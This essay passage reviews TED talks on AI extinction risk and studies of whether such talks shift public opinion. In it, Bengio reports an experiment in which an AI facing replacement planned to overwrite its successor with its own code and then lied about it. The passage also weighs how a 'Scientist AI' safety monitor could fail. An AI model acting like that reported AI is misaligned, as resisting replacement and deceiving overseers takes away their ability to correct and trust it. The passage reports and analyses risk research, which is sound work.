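Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large AI training runs. Governments would track all sales of the specialised chips, monitor every data centre and be willing to risk "a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored one in a country outside the agreement. The month before, an open letter had asked developers to pause for at least six months, and he said that six months was nowhere near enough. He did not expect governments to agree to the ban.

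Anderson told Yudkowsky that some people in AI feared he could be a destructive figure, and asked whether anything was justifiable to prevent the outcome he predicted. Yudkowsky said no. He wanted states to act under international agreements and had never proposed that individuals use violence, which he said would not work. He added that all international agreements ultimately rest on force.

That last claim is too strong. Most trade agreements survive because each country expects to lose if the others retaliate in kind. His position also contains a tension, because a government that believed a secret training run would kill everyone, including the people who started it, would not need the threat of bombs. The threat is meant for governments that don't believe him, who are also the most likely to treat an attack on a data centre as an ordinary act of war.

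### The leak and the official title

The public first saw the talk by accident. On 7 May, the LessWrong post *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (bayesed, 2023) linked to a YouTube copy titled *Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence*. Commenters on the post traced the copy to TEDxKanke, a TEDx group in India. The video soon became private, but by then some viewers had taken it for a TEDx talk and so assumed that a local volunteer had chosen it.

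TED's podcast carried the official version of Yudkowsky's talk on 11 July, twelve weeks after the session, whereas Brockman's talk was online within about two weeks. TED's *Ideas change everything* gives the length of Yudkowsky's video as 10 minutes 32 seconds, so Anderson's questions and Yudkowsky's answers take up more than a third of it. TED called it *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, although Yudkowsky had said that he expected everyone to die. Bostrom's 2015 talk and Harris's 2016 talk also have questions as titles. A question is a fair way to present a disputed forecast, but TED titled Marcus's talk with a statement that the risks are urgent.

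### How the claims of 2023 have held up

Marcus (2024) reviewed the session in *TED, AI, and the test of time*, published the day TED2024 opened. He divided the speakers into optimists, one pessimist (Yudkowsky) and two realists (Choi and himself), and concluded that the realists had done best. He was judging his own performance, but he had evidence. Image generators still had trouble with the alphabet. The *Wall Street Journal* had published a scathing review of Khan's tutor, which made mistakes in basic mathematics. Reviewers had also panned the Humane AI pin, a wearable assistant launched at TED2023.

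Later progress has made much of this out of date. Image generators can now spell. Mistakes in school mathematics are a poor guide to a technology that has since moved on to research mathematics. As for assistants, TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026) reports that the programmer Peter Steinberger told TED2026 about an AI agent he had built that improvised a way to translate speech in nine seconds, without being programmed to do so. Today's leading models also correctly answer most of the simple common-sense questions that the systems of 2023 got wrong. Choi's claim that size alone would not be enough is harder to judge, because developers changed their training methods as well as making models bigger.

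Marcus's warnings about misuse have aged better. Criminals do use cloned voices, and even the best models still sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.

Marcus responded to Yudkowsky's warning by noting in his review that AI had not killed everyone so far. This is very weak evidence against the warning, since Yudkowsky gave no date and nobody would have been alive to write the review if AI had killed everyone. Marcus also thought that AI was no closer than a year earlier to having the means or the motive to destroy humanity. That would be hard to say about the means today. The evidence on motive is more mixed, as the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues illustrates.

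### From TED AI to TED2025

TED held its first conference devoted to AI in San Francisco in October 2023. Anderson said it was possibly "the most TED content in a single day", according to Ars Technica's *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we've created "the new electricity"* (2023). Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, opened the conference by arguing that AI would not wipe out humanity and was the solution rather than the problem. Tegmark told the same audience to expect machines to take control, perhaps in only two or three years. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who also spoke, was glad to hear both sides but wished the two men had discussed the question with each other.

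Topol also reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, stood by his 2009 forecast of a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do every cognitive task people can by 2028. That forecast once looked eccentric but is close to what Lifland and colleagues now predict. For Topol's own talk, which was on medicine, TED's fact-checkers asked for almost every paper he cited and rejected one because no journal had published it, but checking citations can't do much about a bad forecast.

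Like Yudkowsky, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, started her TED2024 talk from the premise that even experts do not understand AI systems, but she drew a much milder conclusion. She argued that governments could still require companies to disclose what they build, report accidents and let outside auditors examine their work.

AI was prominent again at TED2025, where speakers praised it and warned about it, according to WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025). Shimabukuro, in a summary written with the help of Google's Gemini, describes four of the main contributions, including those of Eric Schmidt and Tristan Harris. Schmidt, who once ran Google, said that people were underrating AI and that a pause would hand the lead to rival countries. Harris, a technology ethicist, said that releasing powerful AI to everyone leads to chaos and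 concentrating it in a few hands leads to dystopia. He wanted a narrow path between the two, where anyone who gains power from AI also takes responsibility for it.

Bengio gave the main stage its fullest warning about extinction since Yudkowsky's. He worried less about intelligence itself than about agency, the ability to plan and act towards goals. He said the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In one experiment, an AI learned that a newer version would replace it. It planned to overwrite that version with its own code, and then lied about it.

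He proposed a "Scientist AI" that would predict what happens in the world but have no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check other systems. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause serious harm, and a safeguard would block the action if that probability was too high.

This is the sort of plan that Yudkowsky had said did not exist, but it has some problems. With a limit of one in a million, an agent that took ten million actions, each just under the limit, would be expected to cause about ten disasters, so the safeguard would have to consider whole plans as well as single steps. The predictor would also need to understand the agent's plans, so it might have to be about as capable as the agent. Someone could then turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. The design also does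 nothing about companies that choose not to use it. This may be the hardest problem, because an AI that acts is worth more to customers than one that only predicts.

Anderson interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the same conference and pressed him on AI agents that might go rogue or empty people's bank accounts. Altman replied that a good product is a safe product, since nobody will use an agent they can't trust. That answer is reasonable for bank accounts, because customers notice when their money disappears. It doesn't answer Bengio or Yudkowsky, who fear an AI that behaves well while people can still switch it off, because customers would mistakenly trust such an AI.

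### TED2026 and the move away from extinction

Three weeks before TED2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that people had begun using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. The conference mostly fits that description. According to Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026), Malala Yousafzai opened it with a talk about how slowly change comes.

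On the second day, the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said that 50 million American workers could lose their jobs to AI. The philosopher Carissa Véliz warned that using algorithms to predict people's behaviour weakens their control over their own lives, and the author Jonathan Haidt wanted proof that AI is safe before children use it. On the third day, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued against the idea that AI is conscious. None of the talks in TED's reports on these two days centred on extinction. Greene (2026) reports in *Au revoir* that on the last day the commentator Van Jones feared social unrest.

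D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, came closest to the older argument. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) quotes him as saying that if people stay separate from AI, it is "not a tool. It's a replacement". The worry resembles Bostrom's, but Phoenix's solution was for humans to merge with AI. In TED's account, he did not explain why a merged system would still need its human part once the AI part was better and cheaper.

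The change of subject may not last. In July TED (2026) announced the theme of its 2027 conference as "Our terrifying, exhilarating future".

### Balance, spectacle and access

Anderson's own statements are as divided as that theme. In 2023 he compared the arrival of AI with that of the internet, and called it "the most important conversation we will be having". He said technologists, politicians or artists could not have it on their own, because it affects everyone's future. After Yudkowsky's talk he remarked that many others also wanted some kind of international reckoning. These comments show that he takes the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

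The investor at VC Cafe thought that TED had balanced the promise of AI well against its dangers. Marcus, who considers TED an optimistic place, gave it credit for inviting Yudkowsky at all. The guest lists support them, since TED has invited some speakers who want to halt AI and others who want to regulate it, redesign it or speed it up. Anderson also put hard questions to Brockman and Altman as well as to Yudkowsky.

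TED treated those guests less evenly. Brockman had unreleased products to show, while Yudkowsky had a weekend to prepare a six-minute talk. According to Shimabukuro, TED published the Altman interview on 11 April 2025, the day the conference ended, and Bengio's talk on 20 May. News value probably explains much of that gap, since an interview with the head of OpenAI goes stale quickly, but a preference for famous company leaders would look the same from outside.

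Speaking at TED does not always help AI companies. After TED2023, Tim Leberecht wrote in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* (2023) that none of the AI creators on stage had seemed particularly trustworthy, partly because of their obvious commercial incentives.

TED has commercial interests too. TED's *Programs & initiatives* advertises services that help businesses solve their problems, and the consulting firm PwC has run events with TED, including a panel on how to lead as AI advances. PwC promoted the panel with advice on managing the adoption of AI, assuming that companies should adopt it. None of this is evidence that a partner has influenced who is invited to the main stage. Topol made a stronger criticism in 2023, that TED keeps inviting people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone but has them speak one after another instead of to each other.

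## Did the talks change what people believe?

Researchers have rarely tested TED viewers, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other talks, videos and articles about AI risk. The evidence for the TED talks themselves is mainly view counts, applause and online comments.

### Views

TED's website keeps its own count of views, separate from YouTube's.

| Talk | Views on TED's site | Date of count |
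|---|---|---|
| Harris, 2016 | 6,197,515 | 10 May 2024 |
| Bostrom, 2015 | 4,632,705 | Undated |
| Marcus, 2023 | 1,519,061 | 27 July 2024 |
| Russell, 2017 | 1,465,832 | Undated |

The undated figures come from a site that copies TED's pages. It lists 5,024,015 views for Harris's talk, well below the May 2024 count, so its figures for Bostrom's and Russell's talks are probably also out of date and too low. On YouTube, Harris's talk had 3.7 million views and Bostrom's had 2.7 million, though these counts are also undated.

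Harris's two view counts add up to about 9.9 million. Even if every view came from a different person who watched to the end, those viewers would make up roughly one in 800 people alive today.

Total views are a poor way to rank the talks. Marcus's talk had 1.5 million views 15 months after he gave it, while Harris's took nearly eight years to reach 6.2 million, an average of about 800,000 a year. But Marcus spoke just after ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject, and new videos usually gain views faster than old ones.

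A bigger problem is that viewers choose what to watch. Someone who clicks on a talk about losing control of AI may already be worried. View counts also include people who dismissed the speaker's argument along with those who were convinced.

### Laughter, applause and an argument about Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's audience at TED2023 laughed uncomfortably during his talk and gave him a standing ovation at the end. Why they applauded is unclear. One LessWrong reader thought the audience had seen a sincere man who spoke bluntly and wasn't seeking status. Another found it disturbing that people would clap so enthusiastically for such a dire warning. The ovation also fits Bratton's theory that a talk leaves people feeling that somebody is dealing with the problem.

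The LessWrong readers also argued over whether Yudkowsky was the right person to make the case. One reader credited him with getting them into the field, but said he made people look for reasons to disagree and was polarising opinion about AI. As evidence, this reader said that opponents often brought up Yudkowsky's statements with obvious irritation, and didn't do this with Tegmark or with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A second reader had the opposite impression, because Yudkowsky avoids partisan-sounding remarks and Hinton doesn't, and asked what the critic was comparing him with. The critic conceded that Yudkowsky might attract more hostility just because he was the loudest voice, and that this talk, unlike his earlier appearances, hadn't sounded condescending.

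Most of these readers already knew the argument and were guessing how it would sound to people who didn't. One recommended keeping the chess analogy but replacing the exotic technology with hacked nuclear facilities or blackmail. That seems sensible, but nobody had tested it.

What people discuss in online comments also depends on the site. *A Community of Curious Souls* (Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues, 2014) found that people commenting on TED talks tended to discuss the content on TED's own site, but were more likely to discuss the speaker on YouTube. YouTube comments on Yudkowsky's talk might therefore show more about what viewers thought of him than of his argument.

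### Articles and videos

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an experiment that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. In December 2022, 500 American and Dutch adults each read or watched one of ten news items about AI and human extinction, none of which was a TED talk. They answered the same questions before and after.

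Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it more than articles did, which slightly supports the view that TED talks persuade people. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Before the experiment, more than 90 percent left AI out and named events such as climate change, pandemics and asteroids. Afterwards, 40 percent added AI or moved it up their list.

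The second result is weak evidence of a change of mind. A person who has just read an article about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what could cause extinction. The study had no control group that read about something else, and participants could easily guess which way the researchers hoped their answers would move. Georgiadis also put people whose estimates fell in the same category as people whose estimates stayed the same, so it's impossible to tell from her results how many reacted against the message. She didn't question anyone again later, but the Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If that applied here, the lasting rise would be about 3.4 percentage points.

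In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. One of these, an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time*, bears on the LessWrong dispute. It was published about three weeks before his TED talk and raised readers' average estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. Another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by only about 4. This is some reason to doubt that Yudkowsky generally puts newcomers off, although only 50 people read each item, and an average can rise while some readers become more hostile. The LessWrong critic was also complaining about how Yudkowsky speaks, which can't be tested with an essay.

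The Observatory thought that trust in the source explained much of the difference between items. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, whose item made 52 percent of its readers rank AI higher as a cause of extinction. For two Fox News items, trust averaged about 58 percent and the effect about 30 percent. If trust matters this much, TED's reputation could help its speakers. But the items differed in both content and source, and even the two *Time* articles had very different effects on people's estimates.

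The follow-up also shows why it is difficult to credit TED with changes in public opinion. Before seeing anything, 12.3 percent of the April participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9 percent in December. This is an increase of 78 percent, not the 178 percent the Observatory reported. Some of it may be because the second study had no Dutch participants. The Observatory attributed the increase to the flood of news about ChatGPT, which at least 80 percent of the April participants had heard of. Any effect of a TED talk released in 2023 would be hard to separate from the effect of that news.

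### A thirteen-minute talk at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of a TED talk took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better than older designs would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

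*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

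| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two people in the expert row changed their minds, and the experts were self-described. But among the other 78, it is fairly clear that the less people already knew, the more the event changed their views.

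Kestin and Soares found that the groups started with similar estimates, and that afterwards the people who knew least gave the highest ones. This looks more like an overreaction, which might fade once the newcomers had met more objections, than like newcomers catching up with arguments that the others had already taken into account. If they had been catching up, one would expect them to have started with lower estimates and moved towards everyone else's. Perhaps some newcomers had begun with a vague fear and were now answering a question they understood better, but the survey can't distinguish these possibilities.

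Confidence also rose, most among people who had known little. Kestin and Soares took the link between higher confidence and higher estimates as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. I would expect the same link if a persuasive speaker had simply made them feel sure.

The sample was also far from typical. Half of the roughly 180 people in the room did not complete both surveys, and 93 percent of those who did already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median answer to a similar question about extinction and disempowerment was 5 percent. The multiple-choice format may have exaggerated some changes, since a move from 58 to 62 percent crossed into a higher bracket and counted as a rise of 20 points. Finally, Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk,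 and nobody can separate that from the effect of the 48 minutes of discussion that followed, whereas a TED speaker gets a few questions at most.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

If talks like these do raise people's fear of extinction, they may also distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that a focus on future existential risks has this effect in her October 2023 TEDWomen talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*. Her examples of current harm included AI's energy use, its reliance on artists' work without their consent, and its biases.

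*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

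The extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction no matter which headlines they had read.

One result was consistent with Luccioni's view. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, so an occasional result like this would be expected by chance.

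This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that public debate need not be "either-or". But Luccioni's objection was also about where effort goes. A person can consider both dangers serious, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. An experiment on individual readers can't settle whether extinction crowds out other subjects in those institutions.

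### Concern without action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause extinction but think campaigners should mostly talk about something else. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. In several polls, about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet AI ranked low when people named the most important problems. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after reports of suicides linked to chatbots.

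They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them works, and no one in the test had to do anything. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages persuaded many people to write to their representative or none did. The wording of individual messages also affected the results, as one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The search data are more convincing because they record what people did without a researcher prompting them.

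Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and raised public concern. They answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is plausible, and it would mean that raising concern is harder with talks about superintelligence than it was with films about nuclear war. It also suggests that warnings about extinction could become more effective as people experience AI behaving in alarming ways.

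After the Harvard event, 85 percent of respondents strongly agreed that the risk from AI should be a global priority, up from 73 percent before it. But agreeing with a statement on a phone takes little effort, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone later joined a campaign or changed how they voted.

### Recruits

Averages can miss the most important effect of a talk. If one in 100,000 of the views of Harris's talk on TED's site led somebody to work on AI safety, that would be about 60 people, which is a lot for a field that was very small in 2016. No survey of a few hundred viewers would detect them. One person involved in the Existential Risk Observatory's research said that a different talk, by Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, had convinced them of the danger and led them to work on it. They said it had caused them some distress but that they had never regretted hearing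 it.

The Effective Altruism Surveys don't show how many people Bostrom or Harris recruited through their TED talks. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk. In the surveys, members report where they first heard of the movement, and a small share name TED talks. But those members probably saw the philosopher Peter Singer's 2013 talk about effective altruism itself, which was mostly about charity and global poverty.

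In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). This suggests that the public won't always ignore a message about extinction, though it doesn't show that people agreed with the warning or acted on it. TED audiences had been hearing the same basic warning since 2015. But Coxon's warning came when far more people had used capable AI systems, and Coxon had given up a job at a leading AI company to deliver it.
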